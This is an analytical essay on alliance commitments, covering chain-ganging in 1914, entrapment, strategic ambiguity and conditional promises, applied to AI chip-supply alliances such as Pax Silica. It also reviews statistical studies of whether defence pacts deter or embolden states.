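A dispute between two states can also pull in whole alliances. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this danger "chain-ganging", after prisoners chained together so that if one falls off a cliff the rest follow. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder of the alliance dilemma.) They start from Kenneth Waltz's argument that in a system of several roughly equal great powers, each power's survival depends on its partners, so it cannot restrain a reckless partner by threatening to sit out the war. If Austria-Hungary marched in 1914, Germany had to follow, because Austria's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

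Waltz also identified the opposite failure, buck-passing, in which each power leaves the fighting to others, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to do in the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder argue that which failure occurs depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders expect quick conquests, an ally could fall within weeks, so its partners have to help immediately and without conditions. If they expect a stalemate, they can wait. Stalin waited in 1939 because he thought France could hold out for a long time, and its collapse in 1940 stunned him. Christensen and Snyder argue that most leaders had the military facts almost exactly backwards both times, overrating the attacker before 1914 and the defender before 1939.

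Waltz believed that small allies would not drag two superpowers into war, since neither superpower would need them to survive. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* reports a related argument by Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth that weak allies cannot entrap the United States because they depend on it far more than it depends on them. A country that makes most of the best AI chips may be an exception, because it could be militarily weak but very hard to replace. Glenn Snyder thought a strong state depends on a weaker ally mostly indirectly, through its interest in keeping that country out of a rival's hands, but it would depend on a chip supplier directly.

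Beliefs about how fast AI decides a contest could then matter in the way beliefs about the offensive did in 1914. Leaders who think a few months without new chips would settle the rivalry have reason to intervene at once, while those who think existing hardware would last for years can wait to see how the fighting goes. An ally might therefore be safer if its protector overestimated the importance of its chips. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the original theory to American alliances in Asia and expects the rivalry with China to leave allies fewer opportunities to hedge between the two powers.

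### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, declared war on it a month later. Within a week, the Balkan dispute had become a general European war. Russia supported Serbia, and France supported Russia. Germany declared war on both and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war the same day.

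Christensen and Snyder trace much of this to war plans. The German army's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly before the main campaign against Russia, so Germany could not fight a small war in the east. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had planned a limited attack on Russia and a defensive stand against France, which might have kept a war local. The Schlieffen Plan also left few German troops facing Russia, which made Germany more dependent on Austria and more willing to run risks for it.

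France had come to fear abandonment more than entrapment. Russia had given it only tepid support against Germany in the 1911 crisis over Morocco, and some French officials now thought a war that began in the Balkans would be useful because Russia would be sure to join. During a Balkan crisis in late 1912, the Russians tried repeatedly to get the French leader Raymond Poincaré to say that he would not back them, apparently so that they could blame him for their own caution. He told them that France would fight if Russia did. Russia came to fear that Germany would defeat France within weeks, and in August 1914 it invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. The Germans encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

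Britain differed from the other major powers in a way that supports the theory. Protected by the Channel and its fleet, it made the most limited commitment and initially planned to send only about four divisions.

This reading explains the spread of the war better than its outbreak. The same blocs had come through several crises without a general war, and Germany had refused to back Austria in a Balkan crisis as recently as 1913, so alliances did not always draw their members into war. In *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, Tierney (2011) argues that the theory's logic is flawed and that chain-ganging did not start the war in 1914. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain why wars begin, only why European wars grew to cover the continent. The reply is fair, but it limits what critics of alliances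 can conclude from the case, because the alliances may have turned a small war into a huge one without causing the small war.

A rival reading is that Britain helped cause the war by being too loosely tied to its partners. Grey would promise neither help to France and Russia nor neutrality to Germany. He was trying to restrain his partners without alienating them and to deter Germany without provoking it. Snyder thinks any message that serves all these aims is easy to misread. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, later wrote that a timely declaration of British solidarity might have prevented the war. Snyder thinks this is possible, but historians disagree. Grey eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions.

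But much the same British policy had worked in 1911, when Germany backed down over Morocco. Grey also probably could not have made a credible firm promise, because the cabinet was deeply split and public opinion favoured neutrality until German troops entered Belgium. Zagare and Kilgour conclude that Germany's leaders by then preferred a general war to backing down. In their model, uncertain support never deters a challenger with that preference. Four British divisions were also unlikely to worry planners who expected a rapid victory over France. This fits the evidence from Korea that challengers consider whether help can arrive in time.

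The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how the war widened and the other concerns whether Germany would risk war at all. The part about war plans probably applies best to AI. If a defender's only plan for saving a chip plant began with strikes deep inside the challenger's territory, the defender, like Germany, would be unable to fight a small war.

### Why would a defender keep its promise?

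If an ally provokes a war that the defender does not want, the defender could break its promise. Economists call a plan time-consistent if the planner will still want to carry it out when the time comes, and a promise to fight may not be time-consistent. Making the promise is attractive because it may deter the challenger, but once deterrence has failed, keeping it only brings the defender into a war. If everyone can foresee that the defender will not fight, the promise should not embolden the ally. Benson (2012), in *Time Consistency and Entrapment*, also assumes that a defender anticipates its ally's boldness when it decides what to promise, which makes it even stranger that a government would agree to terms that could trap it. Yet according to research Benson cites, allies tend to keep their commitments.

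Some writers argue that leaders keep public pledges because voters would punish them for breaking one. This is probably part of the explanation, but it is weakest in the cases that matter most here, where the ally clearly started the crisis. A leader can then blame the ally, and most treaties leave room for that excuse.

Others argue that states go to war to protect their reputation for keeping commitments. Lind's examples show that leaders take this concern seriously, but their fears may be mistaken. American officials argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the confidence of Japan and the NATO allies, but those allies wanted the United States to stay out. The argument is therefore better at explaining why governments fight than at justifying it, since a false belief about what allies want can still start a war.

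The most convincing answer is that losing the ally can be worse than fighting. Zagare and Kilgour assume such a defender and illustrate its choice with invented payoffs. The defender gets 1 from war, 2 from staying out if the humiliated ally remains loyal, and 0 from staying out if the ally leaves. If the ally would leave with probability q, staying out is worth 2(1 − q) on average, so against a challenger that is sure to fight, the defender prefers war when q exceeds one half. A chipmaking ally that left could sell its best processors to the other side.

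In their model, however, this dependence keeps the peace when the ally is likely enough to leave, because everyone knows the defender will fight and even a determined challenger makes no demand. The risk of war arises when the chance of the ally leaving is just below that threshold. If that chance is 48%, their payoffs imply that the ally stands firm against a determined challenger 96% of the time and the defender supports it in half of those cases, so about 48% of the challenger's demands end in war. The result also depends on the challenger moving first. An ally that could start the crisis itself would have little reason for restraint, since it would know that its protector needed to keep it as an ally.

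This answer also weakens the case against commitments. Lind defines entanglement as pressure to fight that a state would not feel if the alliance did not exist. A defender that would fight for its main chip supplier even without a treaty is not entangled in this sense, because the pressure comes from its dependence on the chips and would remain if it cancelled its promise. It could reduce that dependence by building chip plants at home, but its promise to defend the supplier would then be harder to believe.

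## The case for limited commitments

A defender that limits its commitment wants the challenger to believe that the defender would intervene against an unprovoked attack, but wants the ally to doubt that anyone would rescue it from a war it provoked. Porter and Mazarr take this middle position in *Countering China's Adventurism over Taiwan*, arguing that the United States has options between total commitment and abandonment. How well a limited commitment works depends largely on which part of the promise the defender limits.

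In the crisis game of Benson and colleagues, with the invented numbers used earlier, deterring the challenger takes more than about 0.614 in aid, but any aid above 0.4 gives some allies a reason to start a war if they are free to do so. If allies receive the same aid no matter who starts the war, no amount can both deter the challenger and restrain every ally.

| Promise | Does the challenger make a threat? | Allies that would gain by starting a war |
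|---|---|---|
| Aid of 0.65, whoever starts the war | No | 25% |
| Aid of 0.65, only if the challenger starts it | No | None |
| Aid of 0.4, whoever starts it | Yes, and 50% of crises end in war | None |
| An even chance of 0.65, whoever starts it | Yes, and about 43% of crises end in war | None |
| The same even chance, but the defender's entry also costs the challenger 1 | No, but only just | None |

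### Limiting the trigger

A conditional commitment mainly changes the ally's behaviour. A challenger that attacks meets the same resistance as under an unconditional promise, but an ally that starts the war fights alone. In the game, that ally always does worse than it would have in peace.

The defender has to work out who started the fighting, and wrongly blaming the ally is the more dangerous mistake. In the example, deterrence fails if the defender would blame the ally for the challenger's attack more than about 5.5% of the time, because the aid the ally expects then falls below 0.614. The ally gains from provoking a war only if the defender would wrongly blame the challenger more than about 62% of the time. Raising the conditional promise from 0.65 to 0.9 moves these limits to about 32% and 44%. A defender that doubts it could trace a cyberattack on a chip plant might therefore do better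 to promise more help and keep the condition.

The challenger can also infer from the trigger what it can safely do. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* argues that a clearer American promise would have to define how it applied to blockades and "gray-zone" actions (coercion short of open attack) and specify the response. The neighbour in the chip example could subject every ship leaving the port to a lengthy customs inspection without firing a shot. If the defender widens the trigger to include inspections, it will have to judge who is to blame in many more disputes.

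A trigger does little about an ally that merely refuses to compromise. A government that rejects every offer has not started a war, so it can still claim help when the challenger attacks. The defender could make its help conditional on bargaining, for instance by requiring the ally to offer the challenger some chips at market prices, but it would then have to decide during a crisis whether an offer was reasonable.

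### Limiting the amount or kind of help

The 1656 treaty between Brandenburg and France, which fixed the men and horses each owed the other, is an early example of a capped promise. A cap changes both sides' behaviour because the ally can count on less help and the challenger has less to fear, even if its attack is unprovoked. But under a promise with a trigger, the defender withholds help only when the ally is at fault.

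This is why the arguments for the two limits differ. In the example, a cap could both deter the challenger and restrain every ally only if war cost the challenger more than 0.9, rather than the assumed 0.6. Against a less vulnerable challenger, the defender risks promising a half-measure that makes war more likely. A better reason for a cap is to limit the defender's potential losses from the promise, much as an insurer limits a payout. Benson and colleagues add that promising the right amount to the right partner can make separate restraints on the ally unnecessary, although the ally in their model cannot start a war.

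A defender can also limit the kind of help it gives. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends that the United States move gradually towards supporting Taiwan's defence without committing to go to war for it. Such a limit should make an ally more careful and more willing to pay for its own forces. But it also removes the challenger's fear of fighting a great power, which may be most of what deters the challenger.

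Benson doubts that a powerful state would stick to a cap once it was fighting. This concern applies less strongly to AI support, because a defender can supply processors or model access month by month and then stop, whereas it cannot easily withdraw an army mid-battle. But if the ally started to lose, the defender would face the same pressure to send more.

### Limiting what the promise covers

A limit on coverage excludes particular places or assets from the promise. It restrains the ally if those are the places where it could most easily start a conflict. The 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalists did this by leaving the offshore islands from which they might have started a war outside its firm promise.

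Whether a commitment covers an attack is easier to establish than who was to blame for it, because everyone can see whether a missile landed on a listed island. However, a challenger may treat anything left off the list as open to attack. This does not always happen. Soviet and Chinese officials, for example, dismissed Acheson's 1950 speech about the American defence perimeter. But a chip plant is hard to separate from its surroundings. If a defender promised to protect the plant but not the power station beside it, the challenger would have an easy way to stop production by attacking the power station.

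### Leaving the defender's response uncertain

Under strategic ambiguity, a defender leaves it uncertain whether it will help its ally. Schelling objected that any loophole a challenger can see weakens the threat, and he gave the American treatment of Quemoy as an example. Fearon's model of signalling supports a similar conclusion, since a challenger that sees a half-hearted commitment infers that the defender will not fight. Benson replies that both left out the ally's reaction. If a firm promise would make the ally reckless, even a resolute defender has a reason to avoid making one, so the challenger cannot assume that a vague commitment means the defender will not fight.

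In Benson's (2012) *A Theory of Commitment Design*, the defender first chooses a type of commitment. The ally and the adversary then bargain, and if they fail to agree and go to war, the defender decides how much help to send. Uncertainty about whether the defender will join in shifts some of the risk of war back to the ally. It can also lead both disputants to moderate their demands, which can bring the settlement closer to what the defender wants.

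The best design depends on the defender's power relative to the ally and its adversary, how much the defender values the ally's security, which settlement it would prefer, and how well it can observe the acts that lead to war. Moral hazard matters less when the defender and the ally want the same settlement, and more when the defender is very powerful, because the ally then expects more from its help. A great power that wanted only a steady supply of chips would have good reason to limit its promise if its ally also wanted to settle an old border dispute by force.

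As an example of a promise that is literally a probability, Benson suggests that a government could commit to intervene if two randomly chosen world leaders were taller than a third leader. The condition is random so that neither the ally nor the defender can influence the result. If a legislature or council decides instead, the ally, and perhaps the companies that buy its chips, can lobby that body.

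In the basic crisis game, an uncertain promise works no better than a smaller certain one. An even chance of receiving 0.65 has the same effect as a certain 0.325, which is too little to deter the challenger. Ambiguity works better if the defender's entry would hurt the challenger much more than it would help the ally, as in the last row of the table. The ally then expects too little help to start a war, while the challenger runs too great a risk by making a threat. RUSI's *Why 'Strategic Ambiguity' Trumps 'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan* defends ambiguity by citing Schelling's related point that a country can credibly threaten to "stumble into a war" that it could not credibly threaten to invite.

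*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* presents a formal model in which nobody knows the odds that a defender will intervene to help its ally against a challenger. People who don't know the odds often plan for the outcome that would be worst for them, so the challenger acts as if the defender will fight and the ally acts as if it won't, which is what the defender wants. Ambiguity is an option only for a defender that is sufficiently stronger than its rival. If the two are close to equal and the rival can offer the ally protection, the defender has to commit firmly to keep the ally from changing sides, and it loses some deterrence by doing so.

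A defender might try to create the two beliefs directly by sending each side a different message. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration exchanged secret notes with the Nationalists in which it kept the right to decide whether to help them, while Eisenhower and Dulles spoke openly of using nuclear weapons against Communist China. Benson doubts this strategy can last, because both sides know the defender has a motive to mislead them.

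Ambiguity can also discourage other potential defenders. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that when the strongest supporter will not say what it would do, the others each wait for someone else to take on the burden. This could matter for a chipmaking ally, because a defender may need nearby states to provide ports and airfields.

### Keeping both sides guessing

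Zagare and Kilgour model a defender torn between supporting its ally and staying out. The ambiguity comes from the defender's own incentives rather than from a promise to intervene with some probability. They introduced the game in *Alignment patterns, crisis bargaining, and extended deterrence* (2003) to explain why governments send half-hearted signals when they could send convincing ones, and worked through a numerical version in 2006.

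The defender and the ally do not know whether the challenger is "determined", meaning that it would rather fight than back down, or "hesitant". The defender is also unsure whether the ally is "disloyal", meaning that it would leave the defender if it received no support. In the equilibrium of most interest here, the defender supports the ally half the time. A loyal ally facing a determined challenger gets 2 from compromising, 4 from fighting with support and 0 from standing firm without it. Standing firm therefore also yields 2 on average, so the ally sometimes compromises. If support were more likely, the ally would always stand firm.

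A hesitant challenger gets 4 from leaving things alone, 10 if the ally gives in at once, and 0 if it has to back down. With these payoffs, it never makes a demand when the chance of a disloyal ally is between about 46% and 50%, the point at which the defender's support becomes certain. Below 46%, it tests the defender at least some of the time. The width of that range is not a real-world estimate. Even so, keeping both sides unsure reliably deters hesitant challengers only in fairly special conditions, and it does not deter determined ones.

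The ally's threat to leave does not always help. In the 2003 version, it can dissuade a challenger with only a weak or moderate motive, but it may encourage one that stands to gain a great deal. If the neighbour hoped to win over the chipmaker as a supplier, for example, a crisis that broke up the partnership would itself be a gain. Benson objects more generally that the result depends on the ally having an alternative partner. In the 1950s, for instance, the United States did not worry that Chiang would find another protector.

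### Restraining two rivals at once

The political scientist Timothy Crawford used the term pivotal deterrence for a third party's effort to stop two states from attacking each other. *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence* (Knopf 2006) explains that the third party, or pivot, must be strong enough to affect the outcome of a war, and that the two rivals must fear each other more than they fear the pivot. The pivot can then threaten to stay neutral if a state wants its support before going to war, or to help the other side if a state is counting on its neutrality. Each threat could undermine the other, so the pivot has to leave both rivals unsure what it would do.

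Crawford counts Bismarck's efforts to keep peace between Austria and Russia in the 1870s as a success, along with American efforts to prevent a war between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in the 1960s. He counts Britain's policy in 1914 as a failure, although Knopf accepts that it had some restraining effect on France and Germany in the last days of the crisis. The strategy can also backfire by starting what Crawford calls a "blame game", in which each rival tries to make the other escalate first so that the pivot will not support the side that escalated. Any promise that depends on who started a war gives rivals the same incentive. In a dispute over chips, for example, a government might cut off a rival's supplies in the hope that the rival would strike first and could be blamed for starting the war.

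Crawford argues that pivotal deterrence tends to fail when the rivals have other useful allies. Zagare and Kilgour find the opposite in their model, where deterrence is most secure when the ally has a good alternative. They also doubt his account of 1914, since they think Germany would have been willing to fight France even without Austrian support. The two claims may be closer than they look, because an ally with alternatives is harder to restrain, which is Crawford's concern, but its protector also has more reason to fight for it, which deters the challenger in the model. A chipmaker that could sell to either great power would be in this position. Knopf makes the more practical criticism that a pivot can seldom change the alliances available to other states during a crisis, so the theory provides little guidance to a government already in one.

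### What the Pax Silica signatories promised

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU in June.

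The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its clauses run roughly as follows:

| Subject | What the signatories state |
|---|---|
| Aims | They "affirm" a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. |
| Supply and AI | They "recognize" that reliable supply chains are indispensable to their economic security, and that AI will transform their economies. |
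| Partnership | They declare a "shared vision" of closer economic ties and "encourage" joint work on everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. |
| Industry | They express belief in private investment and support for trusted AI developers and vendors. |
| Access | They "will endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners. |
| Trade and protection | They "understand the importance" of acting against unfair trade and of cooperating to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. |
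| Security | They "intend to further strengthen economic and national security cooperation". |
| Networks | They "seek to build and deploy" trusted information networks, including cables and data centres. |
| Conclusion | They "pursue" a partnership that will build an "economic security order". |

None of this obliges a signatory to defend another, or to supply it with anything in a crisis. The access clause comes closest to a duty to supply, but it requires only an effort, does not define "trusted partner", and gives no quantities or order of priority in a shortage. The security clause has no trigger, and its examples of cooperation concern trade policy and investment screening. The reference to protecting infrastructure is about "undue access, influence, or control", which suggests spying and foreign ownership more than military attack. The declaration addresses only one of the four dimensions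 of scope, by covering almost the whole AI supply chain.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as a non-binding declaration of intent that is mainly a signal. Membership does bring some practical benefits. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, signatories will get "concierge" services to help them buy American AI products.

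A challenger could still mistake the declaration for more than it is. Elcano infers that allies would have priority over mere customers in a disruption, though the signatories did not write this down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that many people initially found the initiative's scope confusing, and that some called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A government outside the initiative might well read it as a plan to cut off its chips. That mistake would probably be more dangerous than seeing a defence pact, because fear of exclusion gives a challenger a motive to act early but no reason to expect a military response.

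An ally could also misread the Pax Silica declaration. The Philippines joined in April 2026, and Manila and Washington plan a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone in the country. A Philippine Senate hearing was told that the zone would attract about $70 billion over ten years. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* argues that Washington will have to involve itself further in Manila's maritime dispute with Beijing to protect the trade routes, and that Manila can use its new economic importance to secure deeper defence commitments. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on the factories rather than the declaration, because the investment would give the United States more to lose in a Philippine crisis whether or not anyone had promised to defend the zone.

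### Can mutual dependence replace a guarantee?

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht hopes that Pax Silica will lead to alliances based on mutual technological leverage. Allies would supply what American industry needs, such as chipmaking equipment, minerals or advanced manufacturing, in exchange for close participation in American AI. He concedes that this gives allies "less unconditional assurance" than an alliance based on shared values. But he thinks the arrangement would better survive changes of government, because an American president of either party would still need the goods. An ally could rely on it as long as it produced something the United States wanted.

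Leicht writes about access to technology, and extending his argument to military protection is a further step. Dependence might give the defender a reason to fight that no treaty could supply. It might also let the defender restrain an ally gradually, for example by delaying a shipment of processors, when its only other threat would be to abandon the ally in a war. But the ally also has leverage, and could use it to demand support in a quarrel of its own. The arrangement is conditional on the ally's usefulness rather than its behaviour, so a reckless chipmaker would still meet the condition.

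He also sees several ways it could go wrong. The United States reportedly halted delivery on a technology deal with Britain while it sought concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy matters. It is also trying to develop its own versions of the industries it values in its allies, so allies may conclude that any deal will last only until the American factories open. The Netherlands would give up its advantage if close cooperation with ASML enabled the United States to make the most advanced lithography machines itself. An agreement that officials can settle quietly when it affects 1% of an ally's economy may become very hard to defend to voters when it affects 20%.

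The main objection from deterrence theory is that contingent support invites testing. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) called it dangerous for the United States to keep its military strength while deliberately leaving its willingness to use that strength unclear for bargaining purposes. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some formal support. In its model, a defender can commit itself by staking its reputation on a threat. If backing down would do too little damage to that reputation, defenders that do not intend to fight can bluff. The challenger then sometimes tests a defender it suspects of bluffing and meets one that fights, which makes war more likely than if the defender had shown its resolve through spending. Very high reputational damage can also make war more likely, by forcing reluctant defenders to fight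 challengers that nothing would have deterred.

The objection is much stronger against some limits than others. If a promise applies only when the challenger attacks first, the challenger learns little by testing it, since the test would trigger the promise. The challenger has good reason to probe when support depends on the defender's domestic politics, or on how much the defender still needs the ally's chips. In the latter case, the challenger might also wait until the defender has opened its own chip plants and lost some of its interest in the ally.

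Sawada and colleagues propose a way to reduce bluffing without binding the defender to fight. Before a government knows how much a future dispute will matter to it, it commits, by law or through an automated system, to a rule that links its resolve to visible military steps. The steps can be cheap because other governments can use the rule to interpret them. The United States' DEFCON alert levels already work partly this way, since each level sets off planned measures that other governments can observe. For a chipmaking ally, a law might tie naval exercises in the region to the share of the defender's processors that the ally supplies. However, the proposal's underlying model includes only a defender and a challenger, so it cannot show whether such a signal would embolden the ally.

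## What two centuries of alliances show

Formal models can explain how a promise might prevent or cause a war, but they cannot show how often either has happened. To find out, political scientists have compared states with allies to states without them, using records that begin just after the Napoleonic Wars. Most combine two datasets. The Correlates of War project lists militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) records what military alliance treaties require of their members.

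Researchers usually organize these records by year and by pair of countries, entering each pair once in each direction. For France and Germany in 1905, for example, one entry shows whether France began a dispute with Germany, and another shows whether Germany began one with France. Researchers can then test separately whether a promise protects an ally from attack and whether it makes the ally more likely to attack.

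### Do defence pacts reduce attacks?

Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) used the ATOP data and found that challengers were less likely to begin disputes with states that had defensive alliances. The finding did not establish whether these alliances also emboldened their members. Johnson and Leeds examined both effects in 2011, using defence pacts from 1816 to 2001. According to a Rice University summary, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a country that joined a defence pact became less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Leeds applied the result to Georgia, then a candidate for NATO membership. Some analysts feared that an American commitment would encourage Georgia to provoke Russia, but she thought the usual pattern suggested otherwise. Georgia could still have been an exception to that pattern.

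The result depends partly on which alliances a researcher counts. Williams (2026), in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, explains that Johnson and Leeds left out secret pacts, treaties that would not apply to the challenger in question, and one-sided treaties that promised the member no support. Williams then ran a cruder test covering 1816 to 2014, which counted any defensive treaty with an outside state, and found no significant effect on attacks by or against the members. He suspects that including irrelevant treaties hid the effect, since a pact against one neighbour gives another neighbour little reason for caution.

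Some pacts also seem to deter better than others. A study by Johnson, Leeds and Wu of disputes between 1816 and 2000 found that deterrence depends on the allies' strength and foreign-policy positions, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). *Do birds of a feather deter better?* (2025) adds that states suffer fewer disputes and wars when their allies are culturally similar, perhaps because such allies handle their own quarrels better and so look more reliable.

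Even where pacts deter, the average effect may be modest. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, analysed 188,326 observations from 1816 to 2000 of pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. In their simplest model, a conditional promise to the target lowered a challenger's odds of beginning a dispute by about 17%. The estimate for an unconditional promise was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Disputes began in only about 1.2% of observations, so a 17% reduction would lower the yearly chance for a typical pair to about 1%.

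In 2015, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers challenged the case for deterrence by defending the "steps-to-war" argument that alliances alarm rivals and so bring the parties closer to fighting. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* reports that they found new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars from 1816 to 1945, but with fewer disputes and no fewer wars from 1945 to 2000. The later period is the better guide to a crisis between nuclear powers. Its lack of a drop in wars is weak evidence against deterrence, because wars between states were so rare after 1945 that even a useful effect would have been hard to detect. Kenwick and colleagues also acknowledged that states tend to seek allies when they already feel threatened, and that they could not fully separate the effect of an alliance from the danger that led to it.

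Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result survived many of their critics' changes. They argued that the one change that did matter might suit a test of the steps-to-war argument but not a test of deterrence, though they thought both arguments could be partly right. Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) offers a way to reconcile them. He used a formal model to work out which cases each side should have left out, then reanalysed both datasets. His results suggest that alliances provoke when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. If he is right, a promise aimed at an established rival is safer than one that creates a new confrontation.

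Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Benson and Smith (2025), in *The window before*, point out that an alliance's deterrent benefits come after a long and complicated period of implementation. If a pact is announced years before the defender can deliver on it, a challenger might have a reason to act early, so a study of newly formed alliances could pick up alarm that later fades. Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025), which covers the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, found that alliances on the whole tend to deter war, but Williams still calls the question unsettled and expects more replies. The evidence leans towards deterrence, most clearly when a pact is public, has a strong defender and applies to the challenger in question.

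### Do unconditional promises embolden allies?

Johnson and Leeds found no sign that pacts make their members more aggressive, but they grouped all defensive pacts together. Benson and colleagues argue that this could hide cases where pacts embolden their members, because many pacts contain terms designed to prevent that. They separated conditional promises from unconditional ones. They also excluded cases in which a state belonged to an alliance that threatened offensive action as well, since such states start more disputes anyway. This removed 2,785 of the 13,238 observations in which the potential attacker held an unconditional promise.

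They expected emboldenment mainly among "revisionist" states, meaning those that had publicly said they wanted to change the status quo with the other state, for example over territory, its regime or its policies. A satisfied state has little to gain from starting a dispute, however well protected it is. The raw counts fit this expectation (the bottom row adds the other two together):

| Potential attacker | Began a dispute, with an unconditional promise | Began a dispute, without one |
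|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | 109 of 159 (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) |
| Not revisionist | 21 of 10,294 (0.20%) | 564 of 174,806 (0.32%) |
| All | 130 of 10,453 (1.24%) | 2,069 of 177,873 (1.16%) |

Revisionist states with an unconditional promise began disputes more often than other revisionist states, by about 20 percentage points. Non-revisionist states with the promise began fewer disputes than those without it. The difference almost disappears across all states, so the evidence that such promises embolden states depends on separating revisionist states from the rest.

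The counts do not adjust for other differences between the pairs, such as whether they were neighbours or how evenly matched they were. Benson and colleagues' full statistical model does, and its probabilities are surprisingly close. A revisionist state has a 32.13% chance of beginning a dispute with no alliance, 32.23% with a conditional promise and 32.49% with an unconditional one. The difference between the two kinds of promise is about a quarter of a percentage point, which would hardly matter to a government drafting a treaty.

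But these published figures seem to understate what the model implies. The model is a logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of a dispute instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. Its coefficients imply that an unconditional promise multiplies a revisionist state's odds by about 1.87, and a conditional promise by about 1.14. Multiplying odds of one in 300 by 1.87 barely changes the probability, while multiplying odds of one to two changes it a great deal. The published probabilities match what one gets by working out each promise's effect for an average pair of states, whose chance of a dispute is about 0.3%, and then adding that tiny amount to the revisionist state's 32%. Applying the coefficients to the revisionist state directly gives quite different results:

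| Promise held by a revisionist state | Published chance of beginning a dispute | Chance recalculated from the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.13% | 32% |
| Conditional | 32.23% | 35% |
| Unconditional | 32.49% | 47% |

On this calculation, the gap between the two kinds of promise is about 12 percentage points, which would matter a good deal. Benson and colleagues compare the two estimates but do not report testing whether the difference could be due to chance. The unconditional estimate also rests on only 159 observations. Some of these may be the same rivalry in different years, which Benson and colleagues allowed for when they calculated the uncertainty.

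A more serious doubt concerns the label "revisionist", which Benson and colleagues took from the Correlates of War project. The project records revisionist aims for the states in its list of disputes, so a state with equally large ambitions that avoided disputes would probably not receive the label. The numbers look consistent with this. Only 1.7% of the observations involve a revisionist state, and in half of these the state began a dispute that year, compared with about one in 316 observations for other states.

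If that is how the label works, many of the revisionist states that did not begin a dispute were probably in one that the other side began. The comparison would then show who began the disputes that occurred, rather than whether a promise led to more of them. Deterrence alone could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a revisionist state begins 50 disputes and its rivals begin another 50 against it. If an ally's promise prevents half of the rivals' disputes, the state's share rises from 50% to 67% (50 of 75), even though it has not become more aggressive.

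Deterrence could account for the whole rise from 49% to 69% only if the promise prevented about 56% of attacks on its holder. The same study's estimates of deterrence are far smaller, so deterrence probably explains only some of the rise. The "revisionist" label could also distort those estimates. When the model controls for whether the challenger is revisionist, the deterrent effect of a conditional promise falls from 17% to about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If states get the label by entering disputes, controlling for it partly holds constant what deterrence is supposed to prevent.

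The totals in the bottom row of the first table do not use the label, so they avoid this problem, and they show almost no emboldenment. But they average together satisfied states that would never start a dispute and ambitious ones that might. A better test would measure each state's ambitions before any dispute began, for instance from its territorial claims.

### Who receives which promise

Even with a perfect measure of ambition, these comparisons would not be equivalent to a randomized experiment, because governments choose which promises to make. A defender writes the terms of a promise based on how it expects its ally to respond.

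That choice can bias the results in either direction. Benson and colleagues suggest that a defender may accept an unconditional pact with a revisionist ally when a threat is imminent or when it sympathises with the ally's aims. Such an ally might have started disputes anyway, which would make unconditional promises look more dangerous than they are. But defenders may also refuse unconditional promises to the allies they trust least. The allies that do receive one would then be unusually careful, and the same promise to a reckless government could have much worse effects than those seen in the data.

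Defenders adjust their terms to manage risk. Priebe and colleagues found that the United States allied with states it considered likely to entrap it, but tried to reduce the risk by making its promises conditional. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, argues that governments manage the dangers of abandonment and entrapment by varying how precisely a treaty defines the event that activates it and how closely it integrates the members' armed forces. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, found that democracies tend to prefer limited obligations or duties to consult, so a comparison of conditional and unconditional pacts may partly reflect differences between the allies of democracies and those of autocracies. Benson and colleagues controlled for whether both states in a pair were democracies, but not for the political system of the defender outside the pair.

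Selection also affects estimates of deterrence. States that already expect an attack are keener to find allies, which makes pacts look less effective than they are. Defenders may avoid countries they think nobody can save, which has the opposite effect. When a challenger considers a threat but drops it because of an alliance, the case appears in the statistics only as another year without a dispute.

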